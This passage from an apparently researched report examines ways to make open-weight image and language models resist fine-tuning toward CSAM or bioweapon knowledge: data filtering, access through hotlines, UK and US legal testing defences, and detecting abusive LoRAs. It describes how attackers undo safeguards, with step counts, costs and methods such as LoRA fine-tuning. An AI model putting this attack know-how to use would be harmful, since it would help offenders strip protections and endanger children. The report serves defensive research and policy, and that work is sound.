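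These figures describe the model as released. Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the restriction with six methods, some of which use fine-tuning, and none worked. But they tested only the version that trains on the forbidden domain, so the results don't show that the source-only version resists retraining.

Later research has continued to treat the idea mainly as a way to protect commercial property. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey and benchmark, describes work up to 2024 on proving who owns a model and limiting it to authorised data. An owner can prove a claim by showing that the model fails on pictures with a secret mark. Neither use requires the model to withstand someone who has harmful examples and plenty of time to train on them.

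The approach would also be hard to transfer to a general-purpose image generator, because the generator's authorised domain would have to include almost everything, including ordinary pictures of children and lawful adult content. A generator pushed away from its training pictures could combine these two into illegal images, so the defender would have to keep at least one of them out of the training data.

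## Leaving the capability out of the model

In training-data filtering, the developer removes the examples from which a model would learn a harmful capability, then trains it on the rest. Immunization and erasure instead start with a model that has already learned from all its training data and change how its weights respond to prompts or to further training. A filtered model doesn't resist fine-tuning, so an illustrator can adapt it as easily as any other. Filtering protects the model because an attacker has to teach it a new capability, which takes more work than restoring one it had already learned.

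Filtering also fits the legal constraint better than most defences, because a filter only has to recognise harmful material. Developers never train the model on that material or simulate an attack.

### Removing biology from a language model

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the data for some models and a version without text related to biological weapons for others.

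The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from the 24,453 documents that accompany the biology part of WMDP, the expert-built proxy. If a document contained at least two of the terms, a small classifier then checked whether it was about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents did not reach the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

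The researchers filtered the main training data with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. They used the classifier only in the weaker of two filtered versions, and only for the last phase of training, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This matters because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

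They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the WMDP documents. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Half of the attack runs used LoRA, the method that defeated TAR. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing biology knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text.

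This is the clearest exception so far to the claim that resilience requires training against a simulated attack. But the test favoured the filter in one respect, because the blocklist came from the same documents the attackers used. A real attacker's material might overlap less with what a developer thought to remove.

Filtering did not stop a model from using information that someone gave it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard alone but trivial with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

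The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about biology to the training data. This did not convincingly help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

### How much work filtering leaves for the attacker

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a high-end processor and costs about $50, provided the attacker already has suitable data. Getting that data is a real obstacle in biology, but not for offenders who already hold CSAM. Truly dangerous biological data may be even harder to assemble than WMDP, which was already expensive.

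A later attack by Rosati and colleagues needed far fewer steps. They trained the more strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP questions instead of documents, and its resistance lasted 126 steps. At a lower learning rate, 510 steps raised the model's score only from 40.8% to 47.6%. Some of the improvement may come from learning how the questions work, since guessing can raise scores on the full test. Even so, resistance to one kind of training text doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

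Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and its effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, for $47 to $79 on the largest model and less on the others. The removed material was also specialist biological knowledge, so filtering isn't durable just because the subject is technical.

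More precise filters work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving biology. They removed individual medical tokens and kept the surrounding text, rather than discarding whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model was as weak on medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Performance fell slightly on biology and not at all on more distant subjects. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning method RMU, compared with 1.5 times for the document filter.

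The absolute amount of text an attacker needs can still be tiny. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as the unwanted subject, and measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a model with about a billion parameters predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

| Defence | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
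| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel. The gap between this and the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is partly because predicting articles is a different test from answering questions about them, and partly because this model was much smaller and had seen far less text. But document filtering alone got no stronger as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew. Undoing it took 130,000 tokens in their smallest model, which was about a ninth the size of this one.

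Their own method, in the last row, interrupts ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents. This multiplied the attacker's work by 20, but it requires training on the material that the filter removed. A developer therefore couldn't use it for CSAM, but could use it for a lawful category that they had decided to remove, such as adult sexual content. Glarou and Jaggi tested it only on text.

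### Security as a game

For image generators, the main study is by Creţu and colleagues, who asked whether removing pictures of children from the training data would prevent a model from producing CSAM. They first defined what success would mean, borrowing a device from cryptography. The attacker plays a game against the developer:

1. The attacker may adapt the model M, by fine-tuning or otherwise, to get M′. They may also leave it as it is.
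2. The attacker chooses a prompt and the random noise from which generation starts.
3. M′ generates a picture.
4. The attacker wins if the picture has the properties they wanted.

If each attempt wins with probability r, then Q is the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one success. The defence holds against this attacker if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time needed to generate and check one picture, and t_max a period that the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years.

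If each picture takes ten seconds and the attacker doesn't adapt the model, preventing the attacker from getting the forbidden picture for 20 years would require the model to produce it at most about once in 21 million attempts. With an open-weight model, the attacker can also spend time adapting it (t₁). Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence should make adaptation about as much work as training from scratch. Existing ways of adapting an image generator usually take less than an hour.

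A test can show that particular attackers fail or that one succeeds, but it cannot show that a model is secure against every attacker, because nobody can try every prompt and every kind of fine-tuning.

### Filtering children out of an image generator

A filter that removes pictures of children first has to detect them. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic detectors, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about pictures, and searches for words in captions. The most sensitive one found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a hand-labelled sample, but it also flagged 35.0% of the pictures of people that showed no child.

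They used this detector on two public datasets. It removed 27.2% of the 2.3 million pictures in the smaller one. By their estimates, about 7% of that dataset showed children, so roughly three quarters of the removed pictures did not, and the detector missed about 9,800 that did. It missed about 519,000 pictures of children among the 34 million in the larger dataset, and commercial datasets contain billions of pictures.

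Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They used images of a child wearing glasses as a lawful proxy for sexual images of children. Human raters judged the results.

Filtering made the forbidden picture harder to get, but 12 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of success with the smaller dataset, and 9 with the larger one. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering added at most about ten attempts, and quotes Creţu's view that this is "not hard enough to stop a determined user". The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked about seven years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures.

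After fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the attacker needed only one more attempt than with an unfiltered model for the smaller dataset, and no extra attempts for the larger one. The age difference shrank to about three years. Filtering also made no significant difference to how well the researchers could teach a model to draw a particular person.

A better detector would not solve this. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by using Sprigatito, a cartoon character released after their version of Stable Diffusion was trained, so it could not have been in the training data. Before fine-tuning, no prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, it could produce the character and also combine it with glasses. In the most successful version, 87 of 100 pictures showed both.

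They conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives open-weight models no protection. That is a fair reading of the results after fine-tuning, but both tests have limits. Glasses are much simpler to add to an image than sexual content, and the training datasets were small by commercial standards. Sprigatito is a kind of cartoon cat, and the model had presumably seen plenty of cats and cartoons, so even a perfect filter for that character would leave in nearly everything needed to draw it.

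### What a filter has to recognise

A developer who wants to keep a model from producing CSAM can remove categories of different breadth:

| What the developer removes | What the filter needs | What stays in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM | A list of hashes | New CSAM, children, adult content |
| All recognisable CSAM | A classifier trained by a body that may hold CSAM | Children, adult content |
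| All pictures of children | A detector trained on lawful pictures | Adult content, and the children it misses |
| All adult sexual content | A detector trained on lawful pictures | Children, and the adult content it misses |

The first two need outside help, since a developer can't compile the hashes or train the classifier alone. They are still the least a developer should do, because a model can learn directly from any CSAM left in its data. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that the industry does not curate data this way comprehensively. Removing only CSAM still leaves a model able to combine children with adult content.

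The two broader filters are meant to prevent that combination. Each would also remove CSAM if it worked perfectly, and a developer can build and test either one without restricted material. Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. A developer whose data contains no adult sexual content could therefore keep the pictures of children.

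Text filters can be trained on rough labels. Rathi and Radford used a language model's internal features to mark which words in a sample were medical, then trained a small classifier on those marks. The labels contained errors, but the classifier learned to filter well. A similar approach might help filter lawful categories of pictures. It would be harder to use for CSAM, because someone would still need real examples to check the classifier for mistakes.

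### The cost of the broader category

Filtering children out of the training data also changes how a model depicts related subjects. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models for a "mother", a "woman" and a "playground", all of which often appear in pictures with children. With the larger dataset, filtering made playgrounds harder to generate, and pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings than photographs. Mothers also looked older with both datasets. A standard measure of overall picture quality showed almost none of these changes, so a developer who relied on it could miss them.

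Some of the damage came from removing pictures that the detector had wrongly flagged. When the researchers switched to filters with fewer false alarms, mothers no longer looked significantly older with the larger dataset. But with the smaller dataset, the new filter, unlike the old one, made playgrounds harder to generate. Larger datasets would probably leave enough playgrounds for a model to learn from, but the remaining pictures would still be unrepresentative.

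Removing adult content would affect most users less, since a model for schoolbooks or advertising has little need of it, but it is hard to decide what counts. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out pictures of children partly because "under 18" is a clearer boundary than "sexually explicit". The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed training pictures that a classifier rated as very likely to be unsuitable, but other researchers found that the model could still produce explicit images. A stricter threshold would remove more explicit pictures from the training data, but also more medical pictures and paintings of nudes.

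The most drastic choice is to remove all images of people from the training data. The developers of GLIDE, an early image generator, trained a version this way and could not get it to draw a person. This would block the combination and most other abuse of people's images, but few users want a general-purpose generator that can't draw people.

With either of the narrower filters, an attacker only has to teach the model the missing half, and lawful examples of both halves are easy to find. Nobody appears to have measured which half takes more fine-tuning to restore. A developer choosing between the two filters would want to know that as much as how far each one reduces the model's usefulness to users.

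### Why biology was harder to restore

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while Creţu and colleagues found that it gave open models no protection. Several differences between the studies help explain this apparent contradiction.

*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works for precise knowledge found only in a small part of a model's training data, and fails for general tendencies. The hypothesis comes from comparing the paper's results with studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made language models easier to misuse. A model can be rude using words it learned from polite text, but it can't work out from unrelated text what a particular experiment found.

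A model can assemble most of a picture of a child from what remains, as it can with rudeness, although such a picture isn't a tendency. A generator trained on pictures of millions of adults can already render faces, skin, clothing and light. It still has to learn how children differ, but it can then apply that to every scene it can draw. Specialist biology, by contrast, consists of many separate facts, and learning one helps little with the next. The same reasoning would also explain why Sprigatito came back so easily, though neither study tested it directly.

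The studies also measured success differently. An attacker on the biology models had to raise an average score across about a thousand questions, whereas an attacker on the image generators needed only one good picture and could discard the failures. If an image generator succeeds a quarter of the time, its protection has failed, but the same rate on a four-option biology test is no better than guessing. Needing only one success is closer to the real threat for CSAM.

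Filtering might still protect an image generator better if it removed more of what a concept is built from, as GLIDE's developers did by removing images of people. Researchers could test this with harmless subjects by training one generator without images of zebras and another without images of any four-legged animals, then comparing how much fine-tuning each needs before it can draw a zebra. If the second needs far more fine-tuning, developers would know how broad a filter has to be and could decide whether the protection is worth the loss to ordinary users.

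## Access through bodies that may hold the material

Unlike filtering, substitute data and written descriptions, scoped access uses CSAM itself in the defender's work. A body that may lawfully hold the material makes limited, supervised use of it on the developer's behalf. The developer receives only a result, such as a list of hashes, a test score or a trained model, and never the images.

Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies arrange this kind of access with hotlines and the police specifically to make their models resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Whether this would work depends on what those bodies are allowed to do with the material and what they are allowed to pass back to the companies.

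### What hotlines and the police may do

According to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, NCMEC is the only group that the US federal government has authorised to handle CSAM. Hotlines like NCMEC store the material, share hashes of it and help to identify victims. They can also train models on it and give other organisations secure access to build prevention and detection tools. But Kale and colleagues write that hotlines cannot directly assess whether a generative model can produce CSAM, because they are not allowed to generate any. The police may generate CSAM and assess models directly, if they have the money and the expertise.

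This division complicates work on fine-tuning resilience, because a defender has to train a model and then check that the defence holds. An American hotline could perhaps run a simulated attack on real images, but it couldn't generate images with the attacked model to check whether the attack had worked. It would have to rely on indirect measures, such as the model's loss on images the hotline already holds. The police would have to run any tests that involve generating images, so a developer might need agreements with both the hotline and the police.

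It is unclear whether even the training would be legal. Hotlines' partners normally build detectors, and fine-tuning an image generator to produce CSAM is a very different activity, even if the hotline destroys the fine-tuned copy afterwards.

### Four forms of access

The forms of access differ in what the developer gets back:

| Form | What the developer sends | What leaves the secure site | Use for fine-tuning resilience |
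|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Nothing | Hashes of known images | Cleaning the training data |
| Embeddings | A network that computes them | Numbers describing each image, or a summary of them | Slowing a chosen classification task |
| Remote training | Training code and a model | Trained weights, or gradients | Any of the standard defences |
| Authorised testing | A finished model | A score or a report | Choosing between defences |

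**Hash matching** reveals the least about the images. A common kind of image hash has 256 bits, while an uncompressed 512 by 512 pixel colour image has about 6.3 million.

**Embeddings** carry much more information. A hotline could compute them from the images it holds and share them. Of the defences described earlier, condition-number immunization suits this best because it can work with features computed once.

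In the simplest case, that method needs only the matrix K = XᵀX, which summarises all the images, rather than a separate embedding for each one. With 512 features per image, K is a table of 512 by 512 numbers, however many images went into it. Many different sets of features give the same K, so nobody could recover the individual embeddings from K alone. A hotline could therefore release K and keep the embeddings. It would have to pool many images, because a K computed from one image reveals that image's features almost completely. But this calculation protects a classifier with a simple linear structure, not an image generator.

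**Remote training** is the most useful arrangement for the developer. The developer writes the training program, tests it on lawful pictures, and sends the program and the model to the holder. The holder runs the program on an isolated computer, destroys the model copies that the simulated attacks produced, and returns the protected weights. The developer's engineers see only summary figures, such as the loss. Alternatively, the holder could return a gradient after each step and leave the developer to update the model. This would need less equipment at the secure site but would send out far more information about the images.

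**Authorised testing** may return only one score, which reveals almost nothing about any image but also gives the developer little to train on. Estimating a gradient by changing one weight at a time would take about one test per weight, or billions for a large model. Scores are still useful for choosing between a few candidates. A developer could train 20 versions of a defence, each on a different lawful substitute, then ask the authorised body which one best resists fine-tuning on the real material. The developer would learn which substitute works best without training any defence on CSAM.

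### Whether weights and gradients could be illegal to hold

A gradient can contain the picture that produced it. Suppose the first layer of a network computes y = Wx + b, where x is a picture written as a list of numbers, and let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to y. Then

∂L/∂W = g xᵀ and ∂L/∂b = g

If an entry of g isn't zero, dividing the matching row of the first result by it gives x exactly. Averaging gradients over many pictures makes recovery harder, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from the gradients of small batches. A gradient from a single abuse photograph might therefore count as CSAM under American law, as some embeddings might. It is safest to keep gradients at the secure site.

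Finished weights combine the effects of many gradients, so they usually reveal less about any one picture than a single gradient does. But image generators sometimes memorise training pictures and reproduce them almost exactly. Pfefferkorn found that federal CSAM law did not cover models trained on abuse photographs, but a model that could reproduce one of those photographs would give prosecutors a stronger argument.

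In Britain, the copies that a simulated attack produces may be illegal under section 72, so they should never leave the secure site. The developer adapted the protected model to resist such attacks, so holding it should be lawful. The developer's position would be weaker if the defence made the model easier to adapt, as happened with some immunized models in Li, Wang and colleagues' tests. A developer would not want to publish such a model after training it on CSAM.

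The developer should also avoid publishing an unprotected version of the same model. Anyone with both versions could compare them, and the differences would come partly from the restricted images.

### The UK technology testing defence

In Britain, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they protect no one until ministers have made the regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, and then authorised particular testers. It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations yet.

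The Act doesn't limit who may apply. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Officials could also test models, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. If ministers authorised the IWF, it could do this testing, which American hotlines cannot.

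Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations. Ministers can attach conditions to them, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw them. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

For England and Wales, the defence can cover these offences, among others:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic generated ones
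- possessing prohibited non-photographic images of children
- making, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator
- possessing a manual on abusing children
- possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing certain intimate images of adults

Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists, and ministers can amend all three. An earlier version of the bill allowed testing only for CSAM. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new clauses also covered material such as advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

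#### Does it allow a developer to train a defence?

The Act defines technology testing activities as those done to find out whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people may use it to create or help create such material. An authorised tester could therefore examine a suspicious LoRA file or prompt a new image generator before its release.

A simulated attack probably also qualifies if the tester runs it to find out how easily offenders could adapt a model. A model that produces CSAM only after fine-tuning still helps an offender to create it. The regulations can cover the offence of making a CSA image-generator, so they could protect a tester who fine-tunes a copy of a model towards CSAM. Checking an existing defence also fits the stated aims, because the UK Government complained that developers could not verify whether their safeguards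 worked.

Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning is a different purpose from testing it. Immunization uses the result of each simulated attack to change the model's weights, so the developer is altering the model rather than investigating it. The Act covers activities carried out "in connection with" testing, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the hope that companies could use the legal defence to "design out harmful outputs". A developer could argue that repeated testing and training therefore form a single process. But the more natural reading is that the tester finds a weakness and the developer then fixes it by lawful means.

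On that reading, the defence would suit a developer who trains on substitutes and sends each version for testing. It would not clearly allow anyone to run IMMA or a similar method on real CSAM. A minister could explicitly allow this in the regulations, but a court could still find that the regulations went beyond the Act.

The scheme is also voluntary. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed it but said testing should be mandatory (Digital Watch, *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, 2025). Companies that publish open-weight models with little concern for child safety are the least likely to apply for permission to test them.

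### American proposals to protect testers

The United States has no federal protection for people who test whether models can produce CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* treats red-teaming with even simulated CSAM as illegal there. Mithani describes several remedies that Pfefferkorn has considered.

Pfefferkorn thinks the most effective option would be a narrow safe harbour, a law protecting companies from prosecution for this testing. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal computer crime law. The president could also issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, though this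 would be hard to do at scale.

Arkansas already has a limited exemption. In April 2025 its legislature adopted a bill that banned possession of realistic computer-generated CSAM but exempted good-faith AI safety evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse material*. The Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) defines adversarial testing as work in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. An independent researcher who downloads an open model might therefore not qualify, and no state exemption protects anyone from federal prosecution.

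OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) proposes safe harbours in every state for good-faith safety work. These would cover safety research, red-teaming and the development of "child protection technologies", which could include training a resilient model. At the federal level, the company asks only for clear protection for image-based red-teaming with the Justice Department.

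According to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would give limited protection to companies that follow official guidance on screening their training datasets and accidentally collect CSAM. As of May 2026, LegiList showed no progress beyond referral to a committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

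| Measure | Protects people who test models | Protects people who train a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safe harbour | Yes | Only if Congress includes it |
| Justice Department letter or executive order | Yes, until withdrawn | Only if the text includes it |
| Arkansas's exemption | Yes, under state law | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's state safe harbours | Yes, under state law | Possibly |
| PROACTIV AI Data Act | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not in the sponsors' summary |

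American reformers, like British ministers, have concentrated on testing. Even with everything these reformers commonly ask for, a company could still have no clear right to use CSAM in training a resilient model.

### Two classifiers built under restricted access

Researchers have already trained classifiers for abuse images without handling the images. For *Detecting Sexually Explicit Content in the Context of the Child Sexual Abuse Materials (CSAM)* (2023), Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut ran their programs remotely on an isolated server, using images that people had reported through an online tool for illegal content.

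They compared a classifier that judges the whole picture with methods that first detect people or parts of the body. The whole-picture classifier did best, reaching 90.17% accuracy after they added neutral pictures and adult pornography to its training data. They also valued the other methods because the results of those methods were easier to interpret. Interpretability matters more than usual when developers can't look at the pictures a classifier gets wrong.

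In a second precedent, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear conversations with its AI models. The agency's experts supplied a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic built the classifier from that list and didn't need the classified weapons information behind it. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) reports that the classifier reached 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

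The first project ran the developers' code where the material was held, while the second gave developers a description of the secrets but not the secrets themselves. Both approaches are possible for CSAM, but descriptions are much more useful for classifying text than for preparing an image generator to resist fine-tuning on photographs.

### Why a resilient model is harder to build this way

Anyone can download a resilient open-weight model, including people who will search its weights for traces of the training images. The holder of the material would therefore have to check the weights much more strictly before release than it would check a classifier, which returns a label or a score and which its owner can keep on a private server.

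A classifier can also fail more often than a defence and still be useful. A classifier that is right 90% of the time can save human reviewers a great deal of work, and its owner can replace it when a better one appears. If a defence stops 90% of skilled attackers, one of the rest can share the adapted model with everyone else, and the developer can't recall it.

Immunization changes the weights of one particular model, so the authorised body would have to repeat the training, including all the simulated attacks, for every new model. By contrast, many companies can use the same abuse-image classifier.

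Working through authorised bodies would also cause delays. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that relying on authorised partners slows even the development of classifiers. When a model performs worse than expected, Thorn's engineers have to wait for a partner's feedback. If a resilience method took 50 experiments to get right, and each took two weeks to approve, run and review, the work would take nearly two years. Several newer models would probably have appeared by then. Developers could shorten this by settling most of the design on lawful data and using the restricted material only for the last few runs.

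### Objections and replies

**Leakage.** The images themselves could escape if someone broke into the secure site, but hotlines and the police already have to guard against that. Remote training adds the risk that pictures escape inside the weights. One possible remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect a model. In its usual form, the holder shortens each example's gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C and adds random noise before averaging over n examples:

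update = (1/n) [Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise]

Limiting the gradients and adding noise to them during training makes it hard to recover any one image, but the noise also weakens training. This method is harder to apply to immunization, because an image used in the simulated attack affects every gradient computed afterwards, so limiting the final gradients would not limit that image's influence.

Offenders might pose as testers to get legal protection for generating CSAM. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only the employees and contractors of particular companies. This would exclude most impostors, but also many independent researchers, who do much of the work on open-weight models. Britain's system of individual authorisations could include these researchers after checks. Those checks can't guarantee that an approved tester will follow the rules, which is why the UK Government wanted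 the power to create criminal penalties.

Any legal protection for large AI companies also faces political resistance. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see safer red-teaming as a favour to companies that deserve punishment. A narrow exemption would address much of this objection, because a company that released a dangerous model or kept CSAM for another purpose would still be liable.

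**Harm to staff.** Kale and colleagues warn that viewing CSAM and trying to provoke abusive outputs can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Remote training can avoid most of this exposure, because a program can process images that a hotline has already classified without anyone viewing them again. Testing is harder to automate, since somebody may have to judge whether a generated picture shows abuse. A classifier could sort the clear cases and leave only the doubtful ones for trained staff. The UK Government promised an expert group to help design safeguards for data security and researchers' wellbeing.

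**Survivors' interests.** The images record crimes against real people, who may not want the images used to develop software, even for a good purpose. Kale and colleagues advise companies to consult survivors about re-victimisation and the incomplete removal of CSAM from training data. Companies should also consult them about this use of the images. A hotline could leave out the images of anyone who objected, but many victims remain unidentified, so nobody can ask them. It would also be very hard to remove an image's influence from a model after the model's release.

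Survivors would also gain a great deal from a working defence, because it would stop offenders from making new images of them this way. But no defence has yet proved reliable enough to promise them that. A method should withstand determined attackers in tests on lawful data before anyone asks a hotline to run it on images of real abuse.

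## Measuring resilience without producing the material

A developer who protects a model without using CSAM still has to test whether the protection works. The direct test is to fine-tune the protected model on CSAM, prompt it and look at the pictures. This involves CSAM as both training data and output, and even an American hotline is not allowed to generate the output. Britain's scheme for authorised testers could cover both, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes it as not yet operational.

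Few developers publish any tests. Kale and colleagues checked the public documents of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Only two of those cards, both for versions of OpenAI's Sora, reported an evaluation for CSAM, and Sora is not open-weight. The other developers may have tested without saying so.

### Three claims that a test might support

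A developer who calls a model safe could mean any of these:

- **The model does not produce the harm.** The forbidden picture rarely or never appears in response to ordinary prompts.
- **The model cannot produce it.** No prompt, starting noise or way of steering the model brings the picture out.
- **Nobody can make the model produce it.** The model still fails after any fine-tuning that an attacker can afford.

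Let r(θ, x) be the probability that a model with weights θ produces the forbidden picture from input x. The claims are then

r(θ, x) ≈ 0 for ordinary x

max over x: r(θ, x) ≈ 0

max over a and x: r(a(θ), x) ≈ 0

where a is any change to the weights within the attacker's budget, including no change. Each line implies the one above it, but not the reverse. The hair-and-eyeglasses models rarely drew the combination until researchers steered them, and no prompt that researchers tried produced the cartoon character Sprigatito until they fine-tuned the model.

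Fine-tuning resilience is the claim that nobody can make the model produce the harmful material. Trying prompts on the released model can disprove this claim but barely supports it, however many prompts fail.

### Evaluation without generation

Sites that host LoRA files need to know which ones adapt a model to produce CSAM, and they can't find out by running them. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check for a concept without generating pictures. It compares how a fine-tuned model and its base model process examples of the concept late in denoising, when the prompt has little influence. It was over 90% accurate on 320 models they had trained and 690 from a public site, covering celebrities, cartoon characters and similar subjects. But it needs reference pictures of the concept, so a hosting site couldn't use it for CSAM.

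Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, replaced the reference pictures with random noise. Their method, Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. Attach the LoRA to its base model.
2. Give the model random noise and run 30 denoising steps.
3. Record the activations in a few chosen layers at every step.
4. Average them over all the steps and many samples of noise.
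5. Pass the averages to a simple classifier trained on LoRAs whose training data is known.

For one layer, the averages are

Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

where Δ is the LoRA's change to the weights, νⱼ is one of m noise samples, and Hₜ is the layer's activations at step t of T. The idea is that a LoRA trained on explicit pictures changes how the model processes any input, even pure noise.

Nobody decodes or views a picture, but the program still carries out the denoising, which could leave a compressed picture in memory. A hosting site would need legal advice on whether that counts as generating a picture.

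#### Tests with lawful stand-ins

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed the method on adult pornography. For each of three image generators, they trained 1,000 LoRAs on pornography and 1,000 on ordinary pictures, with widely varying training settings. For comparison, they trained a second classifier directly on the LoRAs' weights.

Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test LoRAs came from the same datasets as the training LoRAs. When the researchers held back whole datasets, the weight-based classifier did better on two of the three generators. But on those two generators it could also tell apart two sets of ordinary pictures, or two sets of pornography. It had evidently learned to recognise particular datasets as well as explicit content, and recognising particular datasets would be of little use against one it had never seen.

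The weight-based classifier was also easier to fool. The researchers tested both methods on more than 1,000 LoRAs from the hosting site CivitAI. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random explicit LoRA above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they rescaled the weights, removing differences in overall size, the weight-based classifier's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

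#### The test on CSAM

Authorised bodies held a small number of LoRAs made for producing CSAM, and the researchers tested the method on them without possessing the files. The classifier now sorted LoRAs into ordinary, adult and CSAM. It identified every CSAM LoRA, but the samples were small. The fourth column gives the lowest true detection rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence and assuming independent samples.

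| Image generator | CSAM LoRAs | Detected | True rate could be as low as | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | 92% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% | 4.2% |

The classifier also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult LoRAs. Some of these flags may be correct, since people may have trained those LoRAs partly on CSAM.

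False alarms matter because there are so many uploads. CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. At a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, every 100,000 harmless LoRAs would produce about 4,200 false alarms. Staff couldn't resolve doubtful cases by running the model.

The method also relies on restricted material, because the classifier had to learn from real CSAM LoRAs. The researchers had good reasons to withhold how the authorised bodies obtained these, but this makes the result hard for others to repeat. They tested only one way of evading detection, and didn't test merged models, combinations of several LoRAs, or base models that had learned the harm in their original training.

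#### What the method can show about resilience

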